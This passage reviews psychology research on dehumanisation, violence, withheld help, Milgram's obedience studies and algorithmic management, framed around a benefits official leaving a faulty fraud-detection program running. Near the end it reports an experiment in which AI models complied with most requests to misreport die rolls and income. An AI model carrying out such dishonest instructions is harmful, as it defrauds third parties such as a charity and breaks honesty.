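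Dehumanisation and dislike were correlated at 0.40, so the researchers entered both into one statistical model. In that model, the coefficient for dehumanisation was 0.30. If two people dislike a group equally, but one dehumanises it more by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), the model predicts that that person's support for violence will be 0.30 standard deviations higher. The coefficient for dislike was 0.04, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

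This was not yet a fair test of the critics' argument. The critics meant intense hostility, but 63% of the dislike results came from questions about general negative feeling, such as how warm or cold people felt towards a group. Such feelings correlated at only 0.09 with support for violence, compared with 0.25 for anger and similar emotions and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes. If a study measures hostility badly, its dehumanisation score can reflect some of hostility's effect.

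Landry and colleagues therefore ran seven new surveys with 3,773 people in all. Americans judged Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. Russians and Ukrainians judged each other during their war, Israelis and Palestinians judged each other about a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Hindus and Muslims in India judged each other amid religious violence. This time the researchers also asked about hatred, contempt, disgust and anger, and about whether the other group was immoral or stupid. To measure support for violence, they asked about acts including executing captured soldiers, bombing cities full of civilians and, in the Israeli and Palestinian surveys, killing everyone on the other side.

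Dehumanisation predicted support for violence in every sample after controlling for other predictors, such as hatred and authoritarian attitudes. The coefficients ranged from 0.14 among Hindus to 0.40 among Ukrainians, and the pooled coefficient was 0.31. Dehumanisation was significantly stronger than the other predictor in 69% of comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the rest.

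The researchers also asked people directly whether they had meant their ratings metaphorically. In six of the samples, anyone who had placed a group at 70 or lower on a 100-point version of the "Ascent of Man" scale had to choose between two explanations: they had wanted to express some other attitude, or, "in some sense, you believe they are truly less than human". Of the 1,180 who answered, 59% chose the literal explanation. The share ranged from 42% of Russians to 67% of Ukrainians, and only the Ukrainian majority was clear enough to pass the researchers' strict statistical threshold. Those who meant it literally supported violence more than those who didn't, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, even when comparing people with the same level of dislike and the same original ratings.

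This evidence partly supports both sides. Many people say they consider an enemy less than human, but two in five of those who gave low ratings said they had meant something else. A furious respondent might also choose the literal answer because it is more insulting. Anyone who reads a degrading word in a deployer's records has the same difficulty telling whether it was meant literally, and cannot ask a follow-up question.

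The new surveys provide good evidence against the dislike objection for open contempt and extreme violence, but much less evidence about the benefits agency. *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* lists the measures behind the 0.35 correlation. Of the results, 44% used the "Ascent of Man" scale alone, 29% combined it with animal-like traits, and 5% used machine-like traits. The harm studied was also physical. For minor harm such as hitting or kicking, the correlation with dehumanisation was only 0.13, though there were too few such results to be sure that the link is weaker than for killing.

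### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Some people hurt others because they think it is right, and their purpose requires a victim who can think and feel. Manne's example is a man who killed people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and described the attack as revenge on women who had ignored him. He knew that women could think, feel and choose, and this enraged him.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, turned this idea into a prediction. Instrumental harm is done to achieve another goal, such as getting money. The perpetrator does not want to hurt the victim and may feel bad about it, so seeing the victim as having less of a mind should make the harm easier. Morally motivated harm is done because the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. It requires a victim who could have behaved better and who will suffer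 and understand why, so dehumanisation should not increase it. The researchers defined dehumanisation narrowly, as seeing less capacity to plan, feel and have emotions such as love or anger, and kept insults out of their measures.

| Experiment | People | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | People who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (r = −0.39) | No link for executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers (r = −0.01) |
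| 2 | 101 | People who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians approved more of drone strikes that killed them as collateral damage (r = −0.34) | No reliable link for strikes that killed ISIS terrorists (r = 0.11) |
| 3 | 363 | Willingness to break a stranger's thumb for $2 million was 4.64 out of 7 when he was just "a man" and 3.90 when he had a name and a personality | Willingness to do it because he recruited poor women into prostitution was 4.04 and 4.13 |
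| 4 | 352 | Imagining pricking a stranger's finger for $10 lowered ratings of his mind from 4.46 to 3.91 out of 5 | Imagining it as punishment changed them from 3.78 to 3.98, a difference that could be chance |
| 5 | 362 | With a sleeping stranger, ratings hardly changed (2.85 and 2.99) | With a sleeping stranger, ratings rose from 2.98 to 3.60 |

The third experiment is the closest so far to the auditors' choice between "cases" and "families". The stranger with a personality was John, aged 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, who was ambitious and imaginative but also "high-strung and insecure". The researchers mixed good and bad traits to make him seem more human but not much more likable. When money was at stake, people were more willing to hurt the man they knew nothing about. Webber's woodlice study had left open whether this would happen with human victims, and here it did, although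 participants only imagined the harm.

The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of harm is weaker. In the third experiment, the description made a statistically significant difference when the motive was money (p = 0.025) but not when it was punishment. However, a direct test of whether these two results differed gave p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The contrast was significant in the first, second, fourth and fifth experiments, but only the third varied how human the victim seemed and then measured willingness to harm him.

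The participants were all Americans paid 25 cents to fill in an online questionnaire, and none of them could really earn $2 million. A replication by Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) succeeded, according to the entry *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* in FORRT's online atlas of replications.

Fincher and colleagues objected that Rai's team had ignored broader kinds of dehumanisation that might increase moral violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) replied that they had deliberately chosen a narrow definition and that their critics did not dispute the findings. The later surveys suggest that Fincher's side was at least partly right, since blatant dehumanisation strongly predicted support for vengeful acts such as executing prisoners of war. Landry and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because researchers use "dehumanisation"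 for two different things. Overlooking someone's mind could make people indifferent to harm, while openly regarding a group as subhuman could make it seem depraved and dangerous, and violence against it righteous.

The same distinction applies to the parole experiments. Punishing a criminal is morally motivated harm, so Rai's theory would predict Brennan and colleagues' finding that making a prisoner seem more human did not help him. This finding is good evidence that dislike matters in punishment, but it does not show what happens when someone harms people they do not want to punish.

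### The kind of harm that automated systems do

Most harm from automated systems looks instrumental. A deployer wants speed, savings or revenue, and people whom the system flags by mistake are harmed in the process. The benefits official has no reason to want an innocent family to miss the rent, but she leaves the program running because a pause would cost money and create a backlog. Similarly, nobody in the second experiment set out to kill the Iraqi civilians, but people accepted their deaths for the sake of another aim. If the theory carries over from those experiments to offices, an impersonal description should weaken restraint in cases like the official's.

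In wartime, soldiers and analysts who have just lost friends may instead want revenge, and may believe that anyone a targeting system selects deserves to die. Whether a colleague writes "targets" or "men" might then matter less than whether the system has selected the right men. A person could also hold both attitudes, wanting to punish the fighters while regarding nearby civilians as acceptable losses.

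A high fraud score marks a claimant as a suspect, but staff who treat the score as proof will see a cheat, and freezing his payment will feel just to them. Dehumanisation may have little to do with this attitude, since people can be angry at a cheat and still regard him as fully human. *'It's not just immoral!'* (2025) reports correlations between how people judged various kinds of wrongdoing and how human they thought the wrongdoer was. The correlation was significant for acts that hurt others (−0.53) and for degrading acts (−0.68), but not for cheating (−0.24).

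Whether an official is indifferent or angry affects what would change her mind. If she is indifferent, hearing about the children in one of the 800 families might be enough. If she is angry at cheats, she may reply that having children doesn't make the parents innocent, and she would need to hear that the program was wrong about them.

### Contempt that follows the harm

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) tested whether people dehumanise those whom their own group has already harmed. In one study, participants read a story in which humans either were or were not responsible for killing large numbers of aliens, then rated how much the aliens felt various emotions. Those who read that humans were responsible credited the aliens with less of the emotions that people regard as uniquely human. Psychologists call this infrahumanisation, a subtle form of dehumanisation in which people grant a group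 fear or joy but less of emotions such as hope or remorse. The researchers reported broadly similar results when British participants judged Indigenous Australians and when white Americans judged Native Americans.

Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025), in *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, point out that this evidence was weak. The key result in the alien study narrowly missed statistical significance, and two of the samples were small groups of psychology students. Čehajić and colleagues (2009) reported the same effect among Serbs who thought about the genocide of Bosnian Muslims and among Chileans of European descent who thought about colonisation, but neither key test was significant (p = 0.08 and p = 0.83).

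Brennan and colleagues then ran three larger studies, each with 252 British residents. In two of them, some participants read that climate change was harming the people of Lagos in Nigeria and that British residents had contributed to it. Others read that oil companies were to blame for the same harm, and the rest read about Lagos with no mention of harm. The other study was about textile workers, with either British shoppers or company bosses at fault.

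The texts changed how responsible people felt. In the first study, people who had read about Britain's part rated British responsibility at 63 out of 100 on average, compared with 44 among those who had read about the oil companies. But the two groups credited the residents of Lagos with uniquely human emotions to much the same extent. The averages were 54 and 51 for pleasant emotions such as hope, and 44 and 45 for unpleasant ones such as shame. The third study used 64 emotions instead of 16 to make the test more sensitive, and feeling responsible again made no difference.

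People who had read about the harm did attribute more fear, sadness and anger to the victims than people who had not (68 against 43 in the first study), whether or not they felt responsible. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who writes error reports, since it suggests that readers can learn of harm they helped to cause and still recognise the victims' distress. However, British shoppers share their responsibility with millions of others and had done nothing in particular to anyone in Lagos, whereas an official who personally kept a program running has more to excuse. The studies also measured only the emotions that people attributed to the victims, and someone could recognise that a claimant is frightened but still call him a scrounger.

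Rai's fourth experiment gives better evidence that harm can lead to dehumanisation. People saw less of a mind in a stranger after only imagining that they hurt him for $10. But Landry and colleagues found that words for Jews' feelings grew rarer in Nazi propaganda before the mass killing began. Dehumanisation is probably both a cause and an effect of harm, and which comes first may depend on the case.

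Whether dehumanisation comes before or after the harm matters less for a decision about stopping a system than it would for a single act. The sociologist Aliza Luft, whose work Brennan and colleagues discuss, suggests that dehumanising language can help make further violence normal even if it begins after violence has occurred. Suppose the official starts writing "cases" in the spring to feel better about the payments she froze in the winter. The word cannot have caused the harm in the winter, but it could still make her slower to pause the program in the summer.

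### Making enemy soldiers seem more human

The most direct way to test whether dehumanisation has an effect is to change it and see what else changes. Researchers are reluctant to make people more contemptuous, so Landry and colleagues tried to make them less so. They randomly assigned 753 Americans to two groups. In one, 341 people read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance in Ukraine and regretted the invasion. They also watched a video in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt and disgust at their orders to attack peaceful Ukrainians. The other 412 saw neither. Everyone then answered questions about Russian soldiers and about whether Ukraine should commit war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

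The group that saw the material dehumanised the soldiers less, and its support for war crimes was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale (d = 0.40, or four tenths of a standard deviation). If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who had seen the material was less supportive than about 66% of those who had not. The shift is modest, but large for a short article and a video.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the material almost certainly caused the shift. It is less certain that it did so by making the soldiers seem more human, because every measure of dislike also fell. Landry and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate changes. On a standardised scale, the total effect on support for war crimes was −0.33. Lower dehumanisation accounted for −0.24 of this, more than any form of dislike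 did.

But everyone answered all of the questions in a single session, so the material could have turned people against executing prisoners first, and they could then have rated the soldiers as more human to match. Or some third change could have produced both, as the researchers acknowledge. The article's content makes this a real possibility, because a soldier who refuses to attack is less guilty than one who obeys, and that is a good reason not to execute him, however human he seemed before. The word "rotten" caused the same problem in the 1975 experiment. A better test would give people details that make a soldier seem more human without making him seem less guilty, much as Rai's team did with John.

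The study also measured opinions rather than conduct. None of the 753 participants had to decide what to do with a prisoner, and saying on a questionnaire that Ukraine should spare its captives had no consequences for them, whereas an official who pauses a fraud-detection program has to explain the backlog to her ministry. The researchers also paid participants to read and watch the material. Landry and colleagues doubt that people who firmly believe an enemy is subhuman would choose to look at it.

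## Is failing to stop a harm like inflicting one?

Most of the studies so far measured whether people would inflict or approve of a harm, but the benefits official has to decide whether to stop one that is already under way.

Evidence about inflicting harm applies only partly to someone deciding whether to stop a harmful program that her agency set up. Like the participants in those studies, she is responsible for the harm, but she can let it continue by doing nothing, while they had to press a button to give a shock or kill a woodlouse. In studies of withheld help, participants can fail someone by doing nothing, but they did not cause the trouble. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments come closest to her position, because his participants had already started hurting someone and had to decide whether to quit. Even they had to press a switch each time to continue.

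### Withheld help after disasters

Cuddy, Rock and Norton (2007), in *Aid in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, began by wondering whether the people in charge had failed to grasp what the victims, who were disproportionately black, Latino and poor, were feeling. Michael Brown, who ran the American government's emergency agency, had joked by email about how his clothes looked on television while increasingly frantic messages about the crisis went unanswered.

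They tested the idea by handing out questionnaires to commuters at a New Jersey railway station two weeks after the hurricane, and analysed 91 of those returned. Each participant read about a mother searching for her two-year-old son. Some copies called her Tanesha Johnson, to suggest that she was black, and others called her Amanda Johnson, to suggest that she was white. Participants rated how strongly she felt emotions that people regard as uniquely human, such as grief and remorse, and emotions that people think animals share, such as fear and rage. Then they said whether they intended to volunteer for the relief effort.

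Overall, participants credited a mother from the other racial group with less uniquely human emotion (p = 0.02). The gap was clear only among black and Latino participants, who gave the white mother 1.37 on a weighted scale and the black mother 1.77. White participants gave the black mother 1.60 and the white mother 1.67, a difference that could be due to chance.

Among people who had read about someone from the other group, those who saw more grief and remorse in her were more likely to say they would volunteer (a coefficient of 3.41, p < 0.01). On the usual interpretation of such a coefficient, a difference of 0.4 points would nearly quadruple the odds. But only 17% of the people in that comparison, about seven, said they would volunteer, and nobody checked whether they did. With so few people, a few different answers could have changed the result a great deal.

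*Human-itarian aid?* (Andrighetto, Baldissarri and colleagues, 2014) is more useful for the benefits agency because it measured mechanistic dehumanisation too. A preliminary study had found that Italians tended to dehumanise Haitians animalistically and Japanese people mechanistically. The researchers then asked 90 Italian students about one of these groups, both recent victims of earthquakes. A week later, they described the earthquake in Haiti or Japan and asked how willing the students were to help, for example by signing a petition.

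For each group, the form of dehumanisation that matched the stereotype predicted less willingness to help. On seven-point scales, each extra point of animalistic dehumanisation was associated with 0.40 points less willingness to help Haitians, and each point of mechanistic dehumanisation with 0.55 points less for the Japanese. The simple correlations were −0.44 and −0.41, somewhat stronger than the 0.35 that Landry and colleagues found between blatant dehumanisation and violence. Lower empathy statistically accounted for both links, as Bandura's theory would predict.

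The researchers controlled for dislike, but only with a scale of how positive or negative people felt towards the group. Landry and colleagues had found that measures of such general feelings miss much of the hostility that matters. Also, "cold", one of the words in the mechanistic scale, is a criticism of someone's character, but an official who reads a claim number hasn't formed any view of the claimant's character.

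### Grief, rage and who deserves help

A more serious problem with the Katrina result is that grief and remorse are not only uniquely human but also make a person sympathetic, which rage doesn't. Enock and Over (2022), in *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, separated the two properties in four preregistered studies, with predictions and analyses fixed in advance.

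In the first study, 200 British Christians with right-wing views rated the emotions of Christians or Muslims and said how likely they were to donate to a food bank for that group. The study used the usual kinds of emotion and reproduced the older finding. Each extra 10 points of admiration, compassion and empathy went with about 7 more points of willingness to help, on scales from 0 to 100. The next study included contempt, envy and resentment, which people also regard as uniquely human. Each extra 10 points of those emotions went with about 5.5 fewer points of willingness to help. If people helped because they saw someone as human, these emotions should also have gone with more willingness to help.

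Enock and Over then varied the emotions in an experiment, showing 130 people emails in which a colleague or neighbour asked for a small favour. Willingness to help averaged 61 when the sender expressed pleasant, sociable emotions and 34 when the sender sounded angry or resentful. Whether the emotions were uniquely human (46) or shared with animals (49) made no reliable difference.

This is good evidence that the Katrina study measured sympathy at least as much as perceived humanity. It also suggests that people whose payments have stopped by mistake may get less help from the benefits agency if they write furious letters, however justified, even when staff regard them as fully human.

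None of the participants in these studies had a duty to help anyone, but a formal duty to help evidently does not prevent conflict with the people who need it. *Inter-Group Aggression in New Orleans in the Immediate Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Kemmelmeier, Broadus and Padilla, 2008) describes how rescuers came into conflict with the survivors they were there to assist. Drawing on published first-person accounts, the paper explains the conflict by the way each side came to see itself as a group facing the other.

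### One name or 800 families

For years psychologists would have expected the official to pause the program sooner if the auditors' memo named a particular mother. They would have cited the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to a statistic. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) reported this effect in a series of field experiments on donations. They also found that teaching people about the inconsistency backfired.

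The effect of identifying a victim now looks very small or absent. Pooled across 41 results from 22 experiments, the correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who had seen an identified victim would be more generous than about 54% of those who had not, compared with 50% if there were no effect. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiments by Small and colleagues. That attempt, published by Maier and colleagues in 2024, failed, with an estimated effect of zero. Other researchers repeated a well-known experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 1,835 Americans. Participants offered no more to a sick child with a name, an age and a photograph than to one without.

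The evidence from real donations is no more encouraging. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a review by René Bekkers and colleagues, who found that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

There is a similar dispute over how the number of victims affects helping. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to get less help.

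But *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no advantage for the single victim. Meier's *Compassion for all* looked at projects on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and found that those for larger groups raised more money.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports the most telling result for Bandura's theory. In its experiments, a picture or description of one child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. Bandura expects stronger feelings to change conduct. Andrighetto and colleagues' correlations fit that expectation, but these experiments test it more directly because the researchers raised the feeling themselves.

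Personal details did make people less willing to hurt John for money in Rai and colleagues' thumb-breaking experiment. Perhaps such details do more to stop people from hurting someone than to make them help. The official's decision is a little like both, so it is hard to say which result applies to her. According to Lake, one related technique has replicated. Donors give more if they first consider how much they would give to help one person, and then how much to help the whole group. Auditors could likewise ask first how long one family should wait for its money, and then how long 800 families should wait.

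### Where Milgram's participants stopped

In 1961 Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

Milgram ran many versions of his experiment, and *Behaviour Change* (2014) describes four in which he brought the victim steadily closer. The table compares these with versions in which he changed the authority, and also uses figures from 1Cademy's *Situational Factors Affecting Obedience in Milgram's Variations* and The Open University.

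| What the participant faced | Share who went on to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room, who only pounds on the wall | 66% |
| Victim in another room, whose protests are audible | about 63% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experiment moved from Yale to an ordinary office building | 48% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 20% |
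| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | None |

Refusals rose as the victim came closer, and Bandura takes this as evidence that visible, personal suffering restrains people. He also cites Tilker (1970), who found that people in roughly the official's position, with a strong sense of responsibility but no view of the harm, showed little restraint.

But Milgram varied distance, and distance changes more than how human someone seems. Forcing a struggling man's hand onto a plate is difficult and unpleasant, and a victim in the same room might hit back. How human the victim seemed is an even weaker explanation for the last two rows. He was no closer when the experimenter telephoned or when the two experimenters disagreed, yet most people stopped. More recently, Doliński and Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements, and Medical Xpress (2024) reports that people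 obeyed more when the authority was physically near.

In *Questioning the banality of evil*, Haslam and Reicher (2008) point to the conversations between Milgram's participants and the experimenter as evidence that the participants knew they were hurting someone and struggled with their consciences. (S. Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam who distinguished the two forms of dehumanisation.) Many of them carried on anyway. So people can see a victim's pain, be distressed by it and still not stop, which is a problem for any theory that relies on distress to restrain people. Haslam and Reicher think that people side with whichever party they identify with, the scientist or the victim. An official who identifies with her ministry could picture the families clearly and still leave the program running.

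The timing of refusal matters too. The man first cried out to be released at 150 volts. According to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*, 82.5% of participants continued past that point, and most of those went to the maximum. Later researchers, including Doliński and Grzyb, have ended the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. If the pattern holds in offices, the first credible error report is the best chance of a pause, and an official who doesn't act on it probably won't act on the next one either. It isn't clear why most participants who continued past the first protest went to the maximum. Continuing may have made them more committed, or they may have been more obedient all along.

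### Hugh Thompson and other people who step in

Thompson, the helicopter pilot at My Lai, interrupted a harm already under way. Bandura treats him as an example of proactive morality. A soldier could have kept his conscience clear that day by not firing, but Thompson told his gunner to fire on the Americans if they tried to harm the family he was protecting.

Thompson cared about the injured girl from the start, but he confronted the soldiers only after he knew what they were doing. When he first saw her, he did not yet understand what was happening. He marked the place with a smoke signal and radioed for help, then watched a soldier turn her over and shoot her. He saw soldiers firing into bodies in an irrigation ditch and realised that this was a massacre. When he asked an officer to help him get the remaining villagers out, the officer replied that the only help they would get was a hand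 grenade. Later he went back to the ditch and rescued a two-year-old boy who was clinging to his dead mother. He explained that he had "a son at home about the same age".

Thompson's case supports Bandura's view that seeing victims as human can move someone to act, but Thompson also had clear evidence, an armed helicopter and a position outside the chain of command. Most people who work with or near a harmful system have none of these.

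Bandura says less about people who watch or report a harm than about those who commit it. He notes that children who readily excuse bad conduct are also less inclined to help others. He also cites Lerner and Miller (1978) for the claim that onlookers think less of victims whom they hold partly responsible for their own suffering. A colleague in the next office who believes that the claimants filled in the form carelessly could therefore come to look down on them without ever touching the program.

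Bandura argues that whistleblowers will reproach themselves if they keep quiet and be punished by others if they speak, and that what they do depends on which is stronger. Dehumanisation would then silence people by weakening the self-reproach, while a vindictive employer would silence them by making the punishment for speaking worse. Bandura offers this as an explanation, not a measured result. Milgram's study with disagreeing experimenters suggests that punishment from others can be a very powerful factor, because once someone with authority openly said stop, participants could quit without defying the whole laboratory.

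### Other reasons for leaving a program running

Suppose the official reads the memo about 800 cases and does nothing. Dehumanisation is one possible reason, and there are at least four others.

She may have championed the program. People often put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it or because stopping would mean admitting a mistake, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. It also happens in projects that harm no one, as when managers refuse to abandon failing payroll software. If her successor reads the same memo, also talks about "cases" and still pauses the program within a week, commitment explains the delay better than dehumanisation does. The two can also work together. In the 1975 experiment, it was the supervisors in charge of the degraded group who steeply raised shocks that weren't working.

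Another possibility is that leaving the program on doesn't feel to her like doing anything. People tend to judge a harmful omission more mildly than an equally harmful act, and the official might be horrified at the idea of freezing 800 innocent families' payments by hand. It is doubtful that she is entitled to the milder judgement. If someone lets a bath overflow through the neighbour's ceiling, it is a weak excuse that he merely failed to turn off a tap. The agency could test whether this explains her decision by having the program shut down every quarter unless she signs for another. If she had kept it on because that felt like doing nothing, she should now hesitate, since continuing has become an act, but the change would give her no new reason to hesitate if she doesn't think of the claimants as people.

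An official who fears for her career may know exactly what a missed payment does to a family, and say so to her husband but not to the minister. She would probably favour a pause if someone asked her in confidence, or if somebody else would sign the order and take the blame. If she were indifferent to the claimants, these conditions probably wouldn't change her answer much. Milgram's telephone experiment resembles this test, because the experimenter gave his orders from outside the room while the victim stayed where he was. Most people then refused to continue, which suggests that many of those who obeyed face to face had wanted to stop.

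Finally, she may honestly doubt the auditors. They could have drawn a bad sample, or counted as errors some payments that the agency was right to freeze, and a pause would then let real fraud through for six weeks. This reason is the hardest to separate from moral disengagement, because disbelieving evidence of harm is one of Bandura's mechanisms. Her response to the doubt can help separate them. If she wants to know whether the auditors are right, she can have someone check 50 of the 800 files by Friday, whereas asking for a fuller report without setting a date suggests that she would rather not know. Doubt is also a weaker explanation when several separate sources have given warnings, as they had at some agencies that carried on regardless. Another test is whether she demands stronger proof before a pause than she accepted before the launch. She can hardly insist on certainty before restoring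 a family's payments if she accepted a score as enough reason to stop them.

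## Do screens, scores and delegation to software weaken restraint?

The benefits official never sees the claimants, who are hidden behind a screen or an office wall. She knows them mostly by their fraud scores, which reduce each person to a number, and a program freezes their payments so that she doesn't have to. Any of these could weaken her restraint, even if nobody in her office says anything hostile. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but several tested something other than whether automation makes people seem less human.

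### Killing ladybirds by video link

Webber gave woodlice names or codes to see whether students would be less willing to kill them. Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues (2017) instead varied where students sat. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they showed 317 students a black box with a conveyor belt and told them that it ground up insects. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear plastic capsules and had to kill at least two. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others saw and heard it by video link from another room. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died.

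Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than remote students did, but Pacific Standard gives no averages, so the size of the difference is unclear. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country. This made no significant difference to how many they killed, and Rutchick's team concluded that feeling remote mattered more than physical distance.

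The remote students killed more even though they could watch the machine at work. The live picture may have done little to restrain them because a ladybird in a capsule shows no pain or fear. Drone operators, by contrast, could see on camera the people they killed, and Bandura thought this had distressed them.

The experiment also doesn't show that students thought the insects less worth sparing when they saw them on a screen. Students beside the machine may have found the grinding more unpleasant, and those on the video link may have been quicker to suspect that nothing was really dying. Rutchick's team varied the distance and counted the kills, but Pacific Standard doesn't mention any measure of how the students regarded the ladybirds.

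### Workers managed by an algorithm

*Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) describes the reduction of workers to standardised metrics as a central concern about software that assigns, monitors and grades work. In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (2024), Granulo and Caprioli tested how such software affects workers. In five preregistered studies with 3,153 people, they found that employees managed by algorithms were less willing to help others than employees managed by people. They attribute this to employees coming to see other people more as things to use (objectification), which is very close to mechanistic dehumanisation.

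One of the studies, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), was a field experiment with a German van-rental company. The researchers paid about 1,000 gig workers to write advertising slogans. An algorithm guided and evaluated some of the workers, chosen at random, and a person guided and evaluated the rest. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the workers for advice to help others write good slogans. Workers under the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and their advice was worse, although their slogans were about as good.

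The random assignment is good evidence that the algorithm caused the drop. It is less certain that objectification explains the drop, since workers who expected no human to notice their efforts might also have seen little point in being generous.

In another study, participants read about a workplace and were less willing to help if the manager used an algorithm to evaluate performance than if he used no algorithm. Using an algorithm to plan schedules did not have this effect. The effect persisted when a human manager remained in charge of the evaluation, but in a survey of transport and logistics workers it was weaker among those who regularly spent time with colleagues.

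These findings are about people who receive scores, whereas the benefits official reads other people's scores. They would apply more directly to her office if the agency also used software to rank its fraud staff, for example by how many claims they close in a day. A clerk ranked this way might begin to see claimants as units of output, much as Kelman and Hamilton thought officials did with victims. But the gig workers only withheld free advice from their peers, which is much less serious than leaving a family without money for rent.

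Staff who feel like tools could also become hostile. In *A Trickle-Out Model of Organizational Dehumanization and Displaced Aggression*, Lagios, Restubog and colleagues surveyed supervisors, their subordinates and the subordinates' families, with 184 such groups in one study and 175 in another. Subordinates more often reported being undermined by supervisors who felt that their organisation treated them as instruments. The researchers think that supervisors take out their frustration on people with less power, and they found a stronger link among supervisors who feared retaliation from the organisation. Both studies are correlational, so the link may arise because some supervisors resent everybody, including their employer. If the researchers' explanation is right, claimants would be an even safer target for frustrated staff than subordinates are.

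Other research on algorithmic management is mixed. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reviews some experiments that found less motivation under AI management and others that found higher productivity.

None of these researchers showed decision-makers the same people both as scores and as full profiles, which would be the most direct test of how scores affect the people reading them. The closest evidence is still Rai and colleagues' thumb-breaking experiment, in which people were more willing to hurt "a man" for money than to hurt John, whose personality was described.

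### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die ten times in private and reported the results. They earned one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could gain by lying. The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways.

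| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Choose one of three sets of training examples: honest, partly dishonest, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

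The results were almost the same in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate and about half did.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, and so never has to spell out the lie as they would when writing a rule that turns every two into a six.

The fall to 15% is less dramatic than it looks. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so about 14% of people would have counted as honest if everyone had set it at random. Some participants may also have chosen a middle setting because it sounded balanced. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so deniability probably has an effect.

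The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to explain by vagueness, because the participants who wrote rules had to state exactly what the machine should report. The researchers had not predicted this drop. It looks more like Bandura's displacement of responsibility, which can happen without a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human assistant and an AI model, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more often than they asked the human. Similarly, in an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) cite in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people who had to choose a human agent to share out money tended to pick the one who would give away the least.

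These results don't depend on dehumanisation. The dice game has no victim apart from the researchers, who pay out a few extra cents. In a later version, Köbis and colleagues told participants that a 35% tax on their earnings would go to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. On average, participants told AI models to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The researchers did not vary how human the people who depend on the Red Cross seemed. They asked participants about moral emotions, which might have shown whether delegation reduces guilt, but found no clear pattern.

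Delegation can also make people more cooperative, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues found in a game where the whole group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough. Unlike cheats in the dice game, who risk nothing, selfish players in this game endanger their own money too.

At a benefits agency, the way officials give instructions could matter as much as the words they use for claimants. An official who had to write a rule like "freeze the payments of anyone who has moved house twice this year" might think of families who had fled a violent home, and hesitate. If she only asks the contractor to "recover more money", the program might freeze the same payments without her having to consider those families.

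Software also replaces people who might have refused. When participants asked for full cheating, human assistants complied with about 25% to 40% of the requests, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models complied with about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the dice study. Companies have since replaced the four models with newer ones, so these rates may be out of date. A fraud program that only calculates scores cannot refuse. In an office where clerks freeze payments by hand, some might object when the 50th family calls in tears. If a program freezes the payments instead, the agency loses those objections, even if everyone there still sees the claimants as fully human.

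### AI that seems to have feelings

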